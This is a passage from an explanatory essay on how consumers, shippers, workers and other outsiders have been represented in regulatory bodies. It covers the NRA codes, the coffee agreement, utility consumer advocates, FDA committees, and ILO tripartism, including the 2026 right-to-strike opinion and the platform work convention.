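Small firms complained too, because many had survived by charging less than bigger rivals and minimum prices took that advantage away. In March 1934, Roosevelt set up a review board to hear them, with the trial lawyer Clarence Darrow as chair. Hannon (2010), in *Clarence Darrow and the National Recovery Review Board*, describes how Johnson offered Darrow NRA staff and told him to report any problems to Johnson himself. Darrow turned down the staff and persuaded Roosevelt to let the board report directly to the president.

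In about four months, the board held 57 public hearings, reviewed 3,375 complaints and investigated 34 codes. It concluded that big companies dominated the codes and used them to promote monopoly. The film industry drew the most complaints.

The board's work was hasty. One member, the banker John Sinclair, refused to sign the first report and resigned, complaining that the board had no proper research staff and had heard mostly one side. Darrow's general counsel replied that code authorities received notice of every hearing and could cross-examine witnesses. Darrow then signed a separate statement in favour of socialised ownership, which Johnson used to discredit the report. Sinclair's criticism is a good reason to distrust the board's findings about particular industries. But the main finding, that large firms ran the codes, fits what is known about who sat on the code authorities.

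### What the critics won

The clearest victory went to the government, an unusually powerful customer. Time reported that government departments kept receiving bids for cement, steel and other goods that were identical to the penny. The bidders explained that they could not legally undercut the prices they had filed. In mid-1934, Roosevelt allowed companies to bid below their filed prices for federal, state and city contracts. The filed prices remained binding on sales to everyone else.

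In June 1934, less than three weeks after the Darrow report came out, the NRA also came out against most price fixing, in a policy known as Office Memorandum 228. The consumers' board had wanted this for months, but so had economists inside the agency and critics in Congress, and it is hard to say whose pressure was decisive. The policy came too late to have much effect, because half of the eventual 557 codes had been in place since February, including those for most major industries, and Johnson quickly assured these industries that it would not disturb them.

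### What happened to prices and wages

In the best-known estimate of the overall effect, the economists Harold Cole and Lee Ohanian compared actual wages and prices with the levels implied by 1929 figures and later productivity growth. They found that wages were about 25% above those levels in the industries they studied, and prices about 23% above. The estimate includes the period after the Supreme Court struck down the codes in May 1935, because Cole and Ohanian believe the government kept tolerating collusion.

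Taylor objects to treating the programme as a single shock because the codes varied widely. The yarn code was two pages long and covered only labour. The cement code was 24 pages long and included rules for sharing out business and limits on new capacity, and he cites plant-level research that found collusion in cement. In his own analysis, industries with long, complex codes were more likely to succeed in colluding. Many firms also stopped obeying their codes in the autumn and winter of 1933–34. This cheating probably helped buyers in those industries more than the board that represented them did.

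Code authorities did try to stop the cheating. In November 1934, an official of the baking code authority in Washington complained that a baker named Pete Theodor was selling bread for five cents a loaf. Theodor agreed to charge six, the code price. NRA agents went back undercover and caught him selling at five again. Although the lower price benefited his customers, the agents ordered him to give up his Blue Eagle, the emblem that showed shoppers a business was complying. Theodor sold the bakery before the case reached a court.

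For workers, the results were mixed. Some cotton mills had paid as little as $6 a week, and the code set a minimum of $12. The yarn code's minimum of 32.5 cents an hour was below the industry's existing average of 36 cents, but the code cut the working week from 45 hours to 40. Enforcement was weak here too. A Louisiana lumber company openly refused to pay its code's minimum wage, and after almost a year the NRA's lawyers dropped the case.

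Higher minimum pay could also hurt workers who had no representative. The North Carolina History Project blames the tobacco code for layoffs of unskilled workers, most of them black, whom companies replaced with machines. The code lasted less than four months before the Court's decision, so it can hardly have caused all these layoffs. In textiles, a three-week general strike in September 1934 failed to improve wages or conditions.

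Workers' most lasting gain came from the right to organise, which the Act had put into every code. Employers resisted it, and Skocpol and Finegold argue that the resulting conflicts led to the National Labor Relations Act of 1935, which gave independent unions firm legal protection. Business leaders had largely designed the NRA, but they ended up with stronger unions and, in many industries, without the profits they had expected.

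### Coffee importers with half the votes

Buyers had far more power in the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, a treaty that limited how much coffee each producing country could export. Exporting and importing countries each held 1,000 votes as a group. Within each group, members had a few basic votes and received the rest in proportion to their trade, up to 400. Ordinary decisions needed a majority of each group, and the main decisions on quotas needed two thirds of each. The United States had 400 votes, so it could defeat a quota proposal on a first ballot even if every other importer supported it.

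Importing countries also helped enforce the quotas. Each exporter could gain by selling more than its share, and the others would struggle to detect it. The treaty therefore required certificates of origin and let importing members restrict coffee from countries outside the agreement. American customs officers could not fully take part until Congress passed the necessary law in 1965. Even then, some coffee reached members through countries the quotas did not cover.

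The US government helped the coffee sellers' cartel because it feared that a collapse in prices would bring unrest and communism to Latin America, and it was willing to let Americans pay somewhat more to prevent that. The diplomats who represented coffee drinkers therefore had other priorities. When the United States did press a commercial complaint in the late 1960s, it was about Brazil's cheap instant coffee, which was taking sales from American manufacturers. Brazil agreed to tax its exports of instant coffee to the United States, which protected the manufacturers but did nothing for consumers who wanted cheaper coffee.

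The quotas' effect on prices was clearest when they ended. By 1989 the United States was unhappy that exporters were selling coffee to non-members at a discount and that the quotas limited the supply of the better grades its roasters wanted. The members could not agree on new quotas and suspended the quota system that July. Exporters released their stocks, and world prices fell by roughly half within months. Some of the earlier price had clearly depended on the quotas, and so on the importers' willingness to support them.

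### Shippers' councils and the right to be consulted

In ocean shipping, the customers were well organised but had weaker formal powers. From the 1870s, shipping lines on many routes belonged to liner conferences, which set common freight rates. Most governments exempted the conferences from competition law, on the theory that regular services would otherwise break down. Companies that send goods by sea, known as shippers, formed councils to negotiate with the conferences. A United Nations code that took effect in 1983 required at least 150 days' notice of a general rate increase, and consultation if shippers asked for it. The European exemption, adopted in 1986, also obliged conferences to consult shippers, but neither set of rules gave shippers a vote on the rates.

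Shippers got further by turning to public authorities than by dealing with the conferences directly. In 1992, lines on the North Atlantic formed a new agreement, raised rates and held back part of their capacity. European exporters complained to the European Commission, which prohibited the agreement in 1994. In the United States, a law that took effect in 1999 let a shipper sign a confidential contract with a single line, and most cargo soon moved under such contracts. A conference could still publish a common rate, but it could no longer see which lines were charging less.

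Shippers' councils then campaigned to abolish the European exemption altogether, and the EU ended it in October 2008. The effect on prices is hard to isolate because the financial crisis struck at almost the same time, and the slump in trade was enough by itself to make freight rates fall steeply. The lines also kept some means of coordinating. In 2016, the Commission obtained commitments from 14 container lines to change how they announced future price increases, because it suspected that the announcements helped them coordinate prices.

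### Votes, enforcement or organised buyers?

The three cases differ too much for a clean test, but votes seem to matter less than one might expect. Coffee-importing countries had half the votes and used them for years to support higher prices, because their governments wanted to. Shippers had no votes but still helped end the conference system in Europe.

Control over enforcement looks more important, because it gives outsiders something to withhold. Importing countries had this power over coffee. Shippers gained something similar once secret contracts made cheating easy. In the NRA, industry committees and government agents handled enforcement, and the consumers' board had no role in it to withhold.

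Yet American shoppers did help to enforce the codes. Roosevelt asked them to look for the Blue Eagle when they chose where to buy, and a business that lost the emblem could lose customers. The threat would not have worked if enough shoppers had ignored the emblem. Among the coffee importers, a few dozen governments could decide whether to help with enforcement, and the shippers had councils to coordinate them. Rumsey's board had no shopper members to call on, and bread buyers who preferred Theodor's five-cent loaf could only keep buying it until he sold the shop.

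## Do consumer representatives change what regulators decide?

Consumer advocates in the United States appear to slightly reduce the profits that regulators allow electricity companies to earn. Unlike the Consumers' Advisory Board of the 1930s, they can go to court, but they have no vote. Public members of professional licensing boards and consumer representatives on drug committees usually have a vote, but there is much less evidence that they affect decisions.

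### How a rate case works

Most Americans buy electricity from a private company with a local monopoly, so a state commission sets the company's prices in a proceeding called a rate case. The commission decides which running costs are reasonable, how much the company has sensibly invested in power lines and other equipment, and what return it should earn on that investment. *Rate of Return Regulation Revisited* (Dunkle Werner and Jarvis, 2025) gives the example of a company with $10 billion of equipment and an allowed return of 8%, which can collect $800 million a year from its customers to provide that return. Part of the money pays interest on debts, which is fairly easy to check. The rest goes to shareholders, and nobody can look up the return they need, so the two sides argue most about this "return on equity". The commission also divides the total bill among households, shops and factories.

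A consumer advocate is a public office or nonprofit group that argues the customers' side. Legislatures created most of these offices after energy prices soared in the 1970s, and 44 states and the District of Columbia now have at least one (Duncan, Eagles and Suetake, 2026, *Public Utilities Commissions and Consumer Advocates*). Advocates can demand data from the company, and the North Carolina office sends hundreds of these requests in a single case. They can also bring their own expert witnesses and cross-examine the company's. They can negotiate a settlement, which needs the commission's approval, or appeal to the state courts if they lose.

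The right to appeal also makes the advocate's evidence harder to ignore, because a court can overturn a decision that has no reasonable basis in the evidence. In 2006 the Illinois company Commonwealth Edison asked for a return on equity of 11%. The Citizens Utility Board, a nonprofit advocate, hired an expert who used a different method and argued for a much lower figure. The commission's staff recommended 10.19%, and the commission allowed 10.045%.

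Sometimes an advocate has to take a case to the highest court. *The Increasingly Complex Role of the Utility Consumer Advocate* (Katz and Schneider, 2020) describes a Pennsylvania dispute over whether utilities could charge customers for facilities that were not in use. The commission sided with the utilities. The advocate's office appealed and won in the state's supreme court, then again in the US Supreme Court in 1989.

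### What 1,349 rate reviews show

A commission that sides with a consumer advocate might have reached the same decision without one, so individual victories don't show what advocates achieve on average. *The impact of consumer advocates on regulatory policy* (Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller, 2013) therefore covers every major rate review of a US electric utility from 1980 to 2007, a total of 1,349 reviews of 186 companies. Commissions specified a return on equity in 1,095 of these reviews, and it averaged 13.5%.

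The study compared states with and without a publicly funded advocate, adjusting for interest rates, fuel costs, company size, party politics, the commission's staff and experience, and the strength of industrial and environmental groups. It also adjusted for each state's permanent characteristics, so the estimate depends on changes within states, such as the difference in Illinois before and after it created its advocate in 1983.

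Fremeth and colleagues also adjusted for rate reviews that never happened. Companies usually decide when to ask for a rate increase, and they may hold back if they expect a hostile reception. The reviews that go ahead are then disproportionately those where companies expected to do well, which hides some of the advocate's effect. To correct for this, the researchers estimated how likely each company was to have a review in a given year and used the result to adjust their estimate of returns. The correction raised the advocate's estimated effect from 0.33 to 0.45 percentage points.

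| Outcome | Estimated difference where there is an advocate | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed return on equity | 0.45 percentage points lower | $7.9 million a year for an average company, or 3.7% of its operating income; about $6 a year for a household |
| Chance of a rate review in a given year | 14 percentage points lower | Not estimated |
| Household price divided by business price | 0.12 lower, against an average of 1.38 | About $42 a year for a household |

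The drop in reviews is large, since companies had one in only about 28% of years. Fremeth and colleagues think companies facing an advocate control costs more tightly and delay asking for increases. Both would help customers while costs are rising. When interest rates are falling, though, a long wait between reviews can hurt customers, because an old, generous return stays in force. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis found that each extra year between reviews was associated with a gap about 0.14 percentage points wider between the allowed return and the government bond yield.

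Households gained about seven times as much from the change in relative prices ($42) as from lower returns ($6), so most of their gain came from business customers rather than shareholders. Most advocates have a legal duty to represent all customers, but elected politicians, who need households' votes, appoint many of them. The $42 figure is shaky because it relies on just three states that created advocates between 1990 and 2007. The $6 figure is a better guide to what customers won from the company itself.

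### Did the advocates cause the difference?

The states that created advocates tended to have steeper increases in fuel costs and narrow Democratic majorities, so differences in their regulators' decisions may not be due to the advocates. Adjusting for a state's permanent characteristics doesn't solve this problem if its politics changed around the time it created an advocate. Public anger about electricity bills could have produced both an advocate and tougher commissioners, and a comparison would then attribute the commissioners' effect to the advocate.

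Fremeth and colleagues tried to address this problem by using state ombudsmen, officials who investigate citizens' complaints about government. Twenty states had one, and those states were more likely to have a consumer advocate. Ombudsmen take no part in rate cases, so they should have no direct effect on returns. When the researchers used the presence of an ombudsman to predict the presence of an advocate, the advocate's estimated effect on returns rose to 0.83 points.

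This is less reassuring than it looks. We would expect ombudsmen and advocates in the same states because those states have a stronger pro-consumer mood, which could also influence commissioners directly.

Timing is a further weakness. Sixteen of the 33 states with advocates created them after 1980. Seven of those did so in 1981, so the study has only about a year of earlier data for those seven. Allowed returns fell across the country from the mid-1980s, and the study adjusts for falling interest rates but not for all the other national changes from year to year. An effect in this direction is still plausible, and the Illinois case shows how it could happen, but its size is less certain than the precise figure of 0.45 suggests.

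### Florida's settlements

Much of an advocate's work never reaches a final ruling. In Florida, where a legislative committee appoints the advocate, the Office of Public Counsel often negotiates directly with companies. Littlechild (2006), in *Stipulations, the consumer advocate and utility regulation in Florida*, found that between 1976 and 2002 the office settled over 30% of earnings reviews, but only 5% of other cases. Settlements accounted for more than three quarters of the rate reductions from earnings reviews, and the average reduction was seven times as large with a settlement as without one.

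The comparison probably overstates the office's effect, because the office had good reason to concentrate on the companies with the most excess profit to give back. But avoiding legal fees was clearly not the only reason to settle. In *The Bird in Hand* (2007), Littlechild reported that settlements had largely replaced litigation in Florida's electricity sector, even though litigating cost very little compared with the revenue at stake.

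Negotiators can also be impatient. *A study of the negotiated-settlement practice in regulation* estimated each side's priorities from Florida data and found that both gave more weight to the immediate rate change than to later prices or revenue. An advocate who wants a visible cut this year may concede too much for later years.

National data are less favourable to settlement. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis found that commissions allowed returns on equity about 0.3 points lower in fully litigated cases than in settled ones. This is only a correlation, and a company may concede something else in exchange for a higher return, but it is a reason not to assume that every settlement benefits consumers.

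A company can also settle without the advocate. In August 2025 Florida Power & Light reached a deal with many businesses and other groups to raise its base rates. The Office of Public Counsel and some consumer groups opposed it and filed a rival settlement, which the commission's chairman dismissed, according to WUWF's *'Counter proposal' nixed in FPL rate case* (2025). The Indiana Lawyer's *Consumer advocates oppose proposed AES Indiana rate settlement* reported that Indiana's state advocate argued AES Indiana should cut its rates, but the company agreed with other parties to raise them by about $10 a month for a typical home. It had first requested $21. In both cases, the company could show the commission that some of its customers had signed.

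A consumer advocate's decision to sign an agreement can also be controversial. WFSU (2013) reported that Florida's Public Counsel had signed an agreement with Duke Energy about one closed nuclear plant and another that Duke never built. Several other consumer advocates urged the commission to delay its decision and hear from more customers.

### Allowed returns are still high

If advocates were fully effective, companies would earn only about what their shareholders need. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis tested this with four decades of electricity and gas rate cases. They estimated the necessary return with a standard financial model, which adds a premium for risk to the return on safe government bonds. Their central estimate is that allowed returns have generally been 2 to 5 percentage points too high over the past three decades. Under assumptions more favorable to the companies, the excess is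 between 0.5 and 2 points. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis estimate that the excess costs customers about $7 billion a year, with a range of $3 billion to $11 billion.

A reduction of 0.45 points is roughly a tenth to a fifth of the central estimate of the excess. The comparison is crude, since the two studies cover different years and companies. The excess does not prove that advocates are useless, because it might have been larger without them. But most states have had an advocate for decades, and customers there still seem to be paying too much.

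The timing of rate cases is one limit on consumer advocates' influence. Allowed returns rise faster when interest rates go up than they fall when interest rates go down, and companies wait longer to file a new case when their existing return is generous. Advocates can ask a commission to open a review, but they rarely succeed because they first have to produce evidence that the company is earning too much. They can therefore contest a proposed increase but have little say over a decrease if nobody has proposed one.

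### Public members of licensing boards

Licensing boards decide who may work as a doctor, a lawyer or a hairdresser, and they discipline those who break the rules. Members of the profession usually hold most of the seats, and many states reserve a few for the public. Wojcieszak (2021), in *Consumer background and composition on state medical boards*, found that public members hold at least a quarter of the votes on nearly half of state medical boards, and that more than half of all public members had no measurable medical background.

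Public members' inexperience can be useful when the professionals are too forgiving. *Public Members*, an article in a medical regulators' journal, describes a Virginia case in which a doctor's patients had received too little medication. The physicians on the board at first thought the mistake was not terrible, but the public members imagined being the patient and took it more seriously. One of their colleagues was so impressed that he lobbied for more public seats, and in 2001 the state increased them from two of 17 to four of 18.

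Consumer representatives with four of 18 votes can still be outvoted every time, and some of their seats are vacant. Wisconsin boards routinely lack the public members that the law requires, according to the Badger Institute's *Wisconsin licensing boards are routinely in violation of law requiring public representation*. Slivinski, in *Choosing the Gatekeepers*, found that in dozens of states the governor must pick some board members from a list drawn up by the profession's association. Both publishers campaign against licensing rules, but vacancies and appointment laws are easy enough to verify.

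There is little evidence that public members change results. *Privatizing Professional Licensing Boards* (1999) examined legal and medical boards in Georgia, California and Massachusetts, and concluded that citizen members might make boards more acceptable to the public without making them serve it better. Most research on public members looks at who holds the seats, which shows who could outvote whom but not whether, for example, a doctor lost a licence because a public member spoke up.

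### Consumer representatives at the FDA

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts for advice on new drugs, but their votes do not bind it. A standard committee has 11 members, including one consumer representative, and a drug industry representative who cannot vote, according to Urfalino and Costa. Since 1991 the agency has also appointed patient representatives.

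Researchers have barely studied whether consumer representatives vote differently from the experts. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, which covers 2010 to 2021, did not separate the votes of members who represent patients or consumers. It found that the FDA usually followed its committees, and that when the two disagreed, the agency was more likely than its advisers to favour approval. So even if a sceptical consumer representative persuaded a whole committee to vote against approval, the FDA could still approve the product.

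The closest evidence on voting comes from panels on medical devices. Maisel-Campbell, Schlessinger and colleagues (2022), in *Voting behavior during FDA Medical Device Advisory Committee panel meetings*, analysed 49 meetings between 2011 and 2016. Members who were neither doctors nor statisticians had about 2.4 times the doctors' odds of voting against a device rather than for it. A panel's mix of backgrounds may affect its votes. But these members were specialists such as engineers, epidemiologists and bioethicists, so the finding is weak evidence about laypeople. The panels backed approval in 43 of the 49 meetings and tied in only one, which suggests that a single vote seldom decided the result.

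The evidence on representatives' ties to industry is better. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, studied 234 voting meetings of drug committees from 2013 to 2022. At 38% of them, a patient or consumer representative was active in an advocacy group that drug companies helped to fund. At 11%, the group had received money from the company whose drug the committee was reviewing. Representatives often did not disclose these ties at the meeting.

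Such a tie doesn't prove capture. Someone who runs a charity for a rare disease may know the patients better than anyone, and may want a drug approved for their sake. Kanter and Mankowitz leave open whether the ties influenced any decision, but they note that at least 60% of committee votes are not unanimous, so one member can matter when a vote is close.

### Who pays the advocate?

There are five common ways to pay for a utility advocate's lawyers and experts.

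| Source of money | How it works | Main risk to independence |
|---|---|---|
| State budget | The legislature grants the office a sum | Politicians can cut it after an unwelcome campaign |
| Levy on bills | Customers pay a small regulatory fee through the company | Steadier, but politicians may still control how much the office can spend |
| Charging the company | The advocate hires experts, and the company pays and adds the cost to its rates | The company has a reason to dispute the expense |
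| Intervenor compensation | A group that takes part in a case claims back its costs | The commission it has criticised may decide whether to pay |
| Members and donors | The group raises dues, gifts and grants | It may favour the issues that attract money |

Political pressure is a danger for consumer advocates. In 2013 Connecticut officials proposed to auction more than 800,000 household electricity accounts to independent suppliers, which they hoped would raise up to $100 million for the state budget. Elin Katz, then the state's consumer advocate, publicly opposed the plan, knowing that this put her office at risk. The advocates whom Katz and Schneider interviewed generally agreed that protection from dismissal without cause made it easier to take such positions. Katz and Schneider knew of no research on whether advocates with more independence get better results.

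Lack of money is a more ordinary problem. The average advocate's office has a budget of $4.2 million and 18 staff, while the average commission has $30 million and 200 staff. Duncan and colleagues quote the chairman of Kentucky's commission as saying he had never seen an adequately staffed advocate's office. Small offices save their experts for the biggest cases. Commissions and companies also now settle many questions in informal working groups, which take up staff time and don't always produce a ruling the advocate can appeal.

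Intervenor compensation can bring in groups with no public budget, but they usually have to cover their own costs first and claim the money back later. NARUC, the national association of utility regulators, describes one state scheme in which groups must prove financial hardship and meet strict deadlines. The utility then pays the award and may count it as an expense. The Environmental Defense Fund's *How Intervenor Compensation Strengthens Utility Decision-Making* argues that good schemes give commissions better evidence and help them manage long-term costs. The fund is an advocacy group, so it has a stake in the question.

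Companies can often recover the cost of their lawyers and experts through the rates they charge. Customers then pay for both sides of the argument, and companies have less reason to economise or drop weak claims. Bolgiano (2025) proposes that commissions tie the amount a company can recover to the merits of its case.

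## What does labour tripartism deliver, and whom does it leave out?

Workers' delegates at the International Labour Organization (ILO) belong to the body that decides, unlike consumer advocates, who have to persuade a commission. Together with governments and employers, they have adopted 193 conventions, or labour treaties, since 1919. The latest, from June 2026, includes rules on management by algorithm. But employers have the same powers as workers, and for more than a decade they used those powers to stop an ILO committee from pronouncing on strikes. People who belong to neither a union nor an employers' association have no delegates of their own.

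### How the ILO makes a convention

The ILO began as part of the Treaty of Versailles, and workers got seats in it when governments had reason to worry about them. *Workers do not Form Organizations to Play Cards* (Novitz and Hendy, 2026) explains the ILO's creation as a tribute to the mostly working-class dead of the First World War, a recognition of what unions had done for wartime production, and a concession made in fear that the Russian revolution would spread.

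At the annual International Labour Conference in Geneva, the four delegates from each of the 187 member states vote individually, so a worker can vote against her own government. The government nominates all four, but it must choose the employer and the worker in agreement with the country's most representative organisations. A dispute over this rule soon arose when the Dutch government chose a workers' delegate whom the largest union federation opposed but three smaller federations, with more members combined, supported. In 1922 the Permanent Court of International Justice upheld the choice in its first advisory opinion. As recently as June 2026, the committee that checks delegates' credentials faced questions about the official delegation from Belarus, where dozens of union leaders are in prison, according to *Workers' rights advance at 2026 International Labour Conference* (2026), by the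 global union federation IndustriALL.

A Governing Body of 28 government members, 14 employers and 14 workers runs the organisation between conferences and decides which subjects the Conference will take up. A committee of all three groups then negotiates the text, usually over two successive years. Committee votes are weighted so that each group has the same total, which means employers and workers together can outvote the governments. They cannot do that in the full Conference, which votes on the final text.

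The adoption of an ILO convention does not bind any state, because each state decides whether to ratify it. Convention No. 87, on the right to organise, is one of the ILO's ten fundamental conventions, yet 29 members have not ratified it. India is one of them, partly because its law restricts strikes by civil servants. Workers' seats at the ILO therefore give them a say in a convention's text but not in which countries ratify it.

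### Supervision without fines

Governments report regularly on the conventions they have ratified. The Committee of Experts, 20 specialists whom the Governing Body appoints as individuals, reads the reports along with any comments from unions and employers, and publishes observations on serious failures. Each June the Committee on Standards, whose members come from governments, unions and employers, picks some of these cases and asks the governments to explain themselves in public.

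Outsiders can start proceedings too. A union can complain to the Committee on Freedom of Association, where governments, employers and workers have six members each. Any delegate to the Conference can file a complaint that may lead to a formal inquiry.

If a government ignores the inquiry's recommendations, the Governing Body can ask the Conference to take whatever action it thinks wise. The ILO first used this power in 2000, over forced labour in Myanmar, and used it again in 2025 against the country's military rulers. The ILO cannot impose fines or trade sanctions itself. At the 2026 Conference, IndustriALL's general secretary said about 450,000 garment workers in Myanmar earned less than $100 a month, and called for an end to the country's trade preferences, which only the governments that grant them can withdraw.

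The evidence on whether supervision works is mixed. The Committee of Experts has counted more than 3,000 cases since 1964 in which a government changed its law or practice after the committee's comments, though some governments would presumably have done so anyway. But 131 countries restricted or prohibited strikes, according to a union index for 2025. Wolters Kluwer's *The right to strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026) notes that this was 87% of the countries surveyed and the highest level since the index began.

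### The employers' challenge

The 1948 Convention No. 87 gives unions the right to organise their "activities" and formulate their "programmes", but it doesn't mention strikes. In 1952 the Committee on Freedom of Association called the right to strike an essential part of trade union rights, and by 1992 the Committee of Experts had concluded that the convention covered it.

Employers' representatives began to object openly in 1989, as the Cold War was ending. They argued that neither the text nor its drafting history supported a right to strike. They also argued that the experts had no authority to interpret conventions, because the ILO's constitution reserves that to the International Court of Justice (ICJ).

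In June 2012 the employers used this objection to block the Committee on Standards. The committee can start work only after employers and workers agree on a list of countries to examine, and the employers refused to discuss any case that touched on strikes. The committee examined no cases that year, so workers with complaints about forced labour or child labour did not get a hearing either.

The committee resumed its work in 2013 but has since left strikes out of its conclusions on Convention No. 87. The employers achieved this by withholding their consent and did not need to win a vote. A joint statement by the two groups in 2015 eased relations but did not answer the legal question.

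In July 2023 the workers' group asked the Governing Body to send the dispute to the ICJ, and 36 governments supported the request. The workers' original letter also asked whether the Committee of Experts was competent to define the limits of the right to strike, but the final resolution omitted that question. CEBRI's *The Right to Strike* reports that the Governing Body adopted the resolution on 10 November by 33 votes to 21, with two abstentions. If employers and workers each voted as a bloc, 19 governments sided with the workers and seven with the employers.

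The employers were unhappy with the method. In *Employers Persist in Advocating for Social Dialogue*, the International Organisation of Employers reaffirmed that it acknowledged a right to strike, but wanted its scope and limits to be negotiated within the ILO. The next day the Governing Body declined to put a new standard on strikes on the 2024 Conference agenda. The choice of route mattered because a new convention would have needed two thirds of the votes at the Conference, while the referral needed only a majority of the Governing Body.

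### What the Court decided

On 21 May 2026 the International Court of Justice (ICJ) advised, by ten votes to four, that ILO Convention No. 87 protects the right to strike. In *Right to Strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026), the Court starts from the convention's wording, which allows unions to organise activities to defend their members' interests. It reasons that a strike is such an activity in the ordinary sense of the word, and that nothing in the convention excludes it.

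The majority then looked at two United Nations human rights covenants, one of which expressly protects the right to strike. All but four parties to Convention No. 87 have joined both. The judges found the drafting records inconclusive. But most states had long treated the convention as covering strikes, and the majority gave "great weight" to the ILO's supervisory bodies, which had done the same.

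Judges Abraham, Hmoud, Tomka and Xue dissented. They did not think that "activities" had to include strikes, and they pointed out that several states had objected clearly and persistently to that reading. In their view, the covenants were separate treaties that could not bind countries outside them. One covenant also lists the right to strike separately from the right to organise, which suggests the two are different rights. UN Geneva's *Right to strike protected under key labour treaty, says UN World Court* quotes Xue calling the majority opinion "an exercise of human rights advocacy rather than treaty interpretation". Pradhan (2026), in *The Right Result, the Wrong Reasoning?*, agrees with the Court's answer but questions its reasoning.

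The opinion is not binding, and it does not define when a strike is lawful. Employers can also maintain much of their second objection, because the resolution no longer included a question about the Committee of Experts' powers. They can accept that the right exists and still dispute what the experts say about its limits, which is close to the position they took in 2023. CEBRI expects they will at least find it harder to reject the experts' basic reading.

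When the Conference met in June 2026, less than two weeks after the opinion, its Committee on Standards examined 23 country cases without a repeat of 2012. The ILO left any formal follow-up to the Governing Body's November session.

### Did the seats settle it?

A court answered a question that employers and workers had argued over for decades without settling. But the workers needed their seats to bring the question to court, since they made the request and probably supplied 14 of the 33 votes for it. Because the ILO is tripartite, the Court also invited six organisations with official status there, including the main union and employer federations, to take part.

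The employers' veto applied only in the Committee on Standards. The workers got around it by using a procedure that a majority could start and the employers could not stop, but they still needed sympathetic governments. One participant told the judges that deciding the dispute without both sides' consent would endanger social dialogue. The Court replied that the ILO's members had already made sustained efforts to resolve the dispute, and that the ILO's constitution did not require them to exhaust internal procedures first.

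The opinion now has to pass through the same committees. If the employers again refuse to let conclusions mention strikes, the workers will have no more control over the agenda than before, even though they have an authoritative legal answer.

### The 2026 convention on platform work

Delivery riders, taxi drivers and online data labellers often get their tasks, pay and penalties from software, and platforms commonly treat them as self-employed. In 2025 the ILO began negotiating a standard for them. Many employers and some governments did not want a binding treaty. *Is this a giant leap in the making?*, from the cooperative federation CICOPA, reports that the proposal for a treaty and an accompanying recommendation passed by 1,480 weighted votes to 1,064. WEC's *International Labour Conference 2025* (2025), written for private employment agencies, reports that negotiators had covered only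 about 15% of the text by the end of the 2025 session.

*The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)* (De Stefano, 2026) reports that the employers' and workers' spokespersons negotiated the convention's hardest articles in private before the committee's chair. These included the articles on responsible use of automated systems, explanations of automated decisions and the closing of workers' accounts. De Stefano assisted the workers' group, so he was well placed to know. Moving decisions into private talks usually takes them away from outsiders, but here governments were the ones with fewer chances to comment.

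The Conference adopted Convention No. 193 on 12 June by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. The United States and New Zealand were among those that voted against it, and the United Kingdom abstained, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026). The text, published as the ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026), contains concessions to both groups.

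| Subject | What workers obtained | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | All platform workers, employed or self-employed | States may exclude "limited categories" after consultation |
| Employment status | The facts of the work count for more than the contract's label | Each country applies its own legal tests |
| Pay | Full and timely payment, and at least the minimum wage for employees | States need only consider a minimum for the self-employed |
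| Monitoring by software | Platforms must disclose it before work begins | States must protect platforms' commercially sensitive information |
| Automated decisions | A written explanation on request, and a review of non-payment, suspension or dismissal | The review is due only "as appropriate" |

Both sides claimed success. Amanda Brown of the workers' group, quoted in Nation Thailand, celebrated the first binding international protection for these workers. Roberto Suárez Santos of the International Organisation of Employers welcomed each country's freedom to determine employment status under its own law.

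The value of the rules on automated management will depend on how vague words are interpreted. Platforms must provide "appropriate human involvement" in explanations and reviews. De Stefano takes this to mean that a person must be able to examine the facts and reverse the decision. A government friendly to the platforms could accept much less, and the recommendation that might have given more guidance went unfinished for lack of time. The convention also applies only to platforms, so a warehouse employee whose shifts are set by similar software gains nothing from it directly. The convention enters into force a year after two countries have ratified it.

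According to IndustriALL, the workers' group also obtained the Conference's agreement to convene a meeting of experts on artificial intelligence and social dialogue.

### Workers without a delegate

The ILO estimated in 2018 that about two billion people, more than 60% of the world's workers, were in informal employment, without proper legal or social protection. Few of them belong to the unions that governments consult when choosing a workers' delegate.

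Established unions can still take up the cause of workers whom tripartism leaves out. The Self Employed Women's Association, an Indian union of poor informal workers, won international union support for a convention on people who work from home. The International Labour Conference adopted it in 1996 even though the employers' group had refused to help draft it, but few countries have ratified it. Domestic workers fared better in 2011, when their own international network took part through the workers' group and the Conference adopted a convention by a large majority.

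The platform convention gives informal workers rights but requires governments to consult them only on some decisions. Before a government excludes a category of platform workers, it must consult the organisations that represent them, where such organisations exist. When it writes the national law implementing the convention, it only has to consult the most representative employers' and workers' organisations. A riders' association outside the main unions may therefore be consulted about exclusions but not about the rules for workers who remain covered.

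Unemployed people have no employer to bargain with, and consumers have no group at the ILO. Ireland tried to include some of these people in its national negotiations.

### Ireland's fourth pillar

From 1987, Irish governments negotiated national agreements with unions, employers and farmers, each usually lasting about three years. Unions accepted moderate pay rises, and the government cut income tax in return. The economy grew rapidly in the 1990s, but in 1996 more than a tenth of the workforce was still unemployed. That year the government admitted a Community and Voluntary Pillar to the talks. It included the Irish National Organisation of the Unemployed, the National Women's Council, charities and a justice office run by Catholic religious orders.

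The new members could negotiate over social policy and sit on the bodies that monitored each agreement, but they had no part in the pay talks and no veto over the result. Unions could threaten strikes and employers could threaten to withhold investment, but a charity for the poor had little leverage beyond refusing to sign.

The Pillar's first agreement, *Partnership 2000*, promised £525 million for measures against social exclusion, well below the value of its tax cuts. A more concrete gain came later, in welfare payments. Members of the Pillar had long wanted to tie the lowest payments to average earnings, and an official working group that included some of them examined the idea in 2001. The government did not adopt a permanent link, but in 2002 it set a target of €150 a week by 2007, in 2002 prices, and met it. It is uncertain how much credit the Pillar deserves, because tax revenue was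 booming and unions also favoured higher welfare payments.

Researchers have disagreed about how much the seats achieved. Joe Larragy's *Asymmetric Engagement* (2014), a history of the Pillar, credits it with modest but real influence, considering how few bargaining resources it had. Rosie Meade was much more critical in a 2005 article, arguing that the state had given community groups recognition without much power or redistribution. The poverty figures partly support both views. Severe deprivation fell sharply during the boom, but the share of people with less than 60% of the median income rose from about 16% in 1994 to about 22% in 2001, because earnings grew faster than welfare payments.

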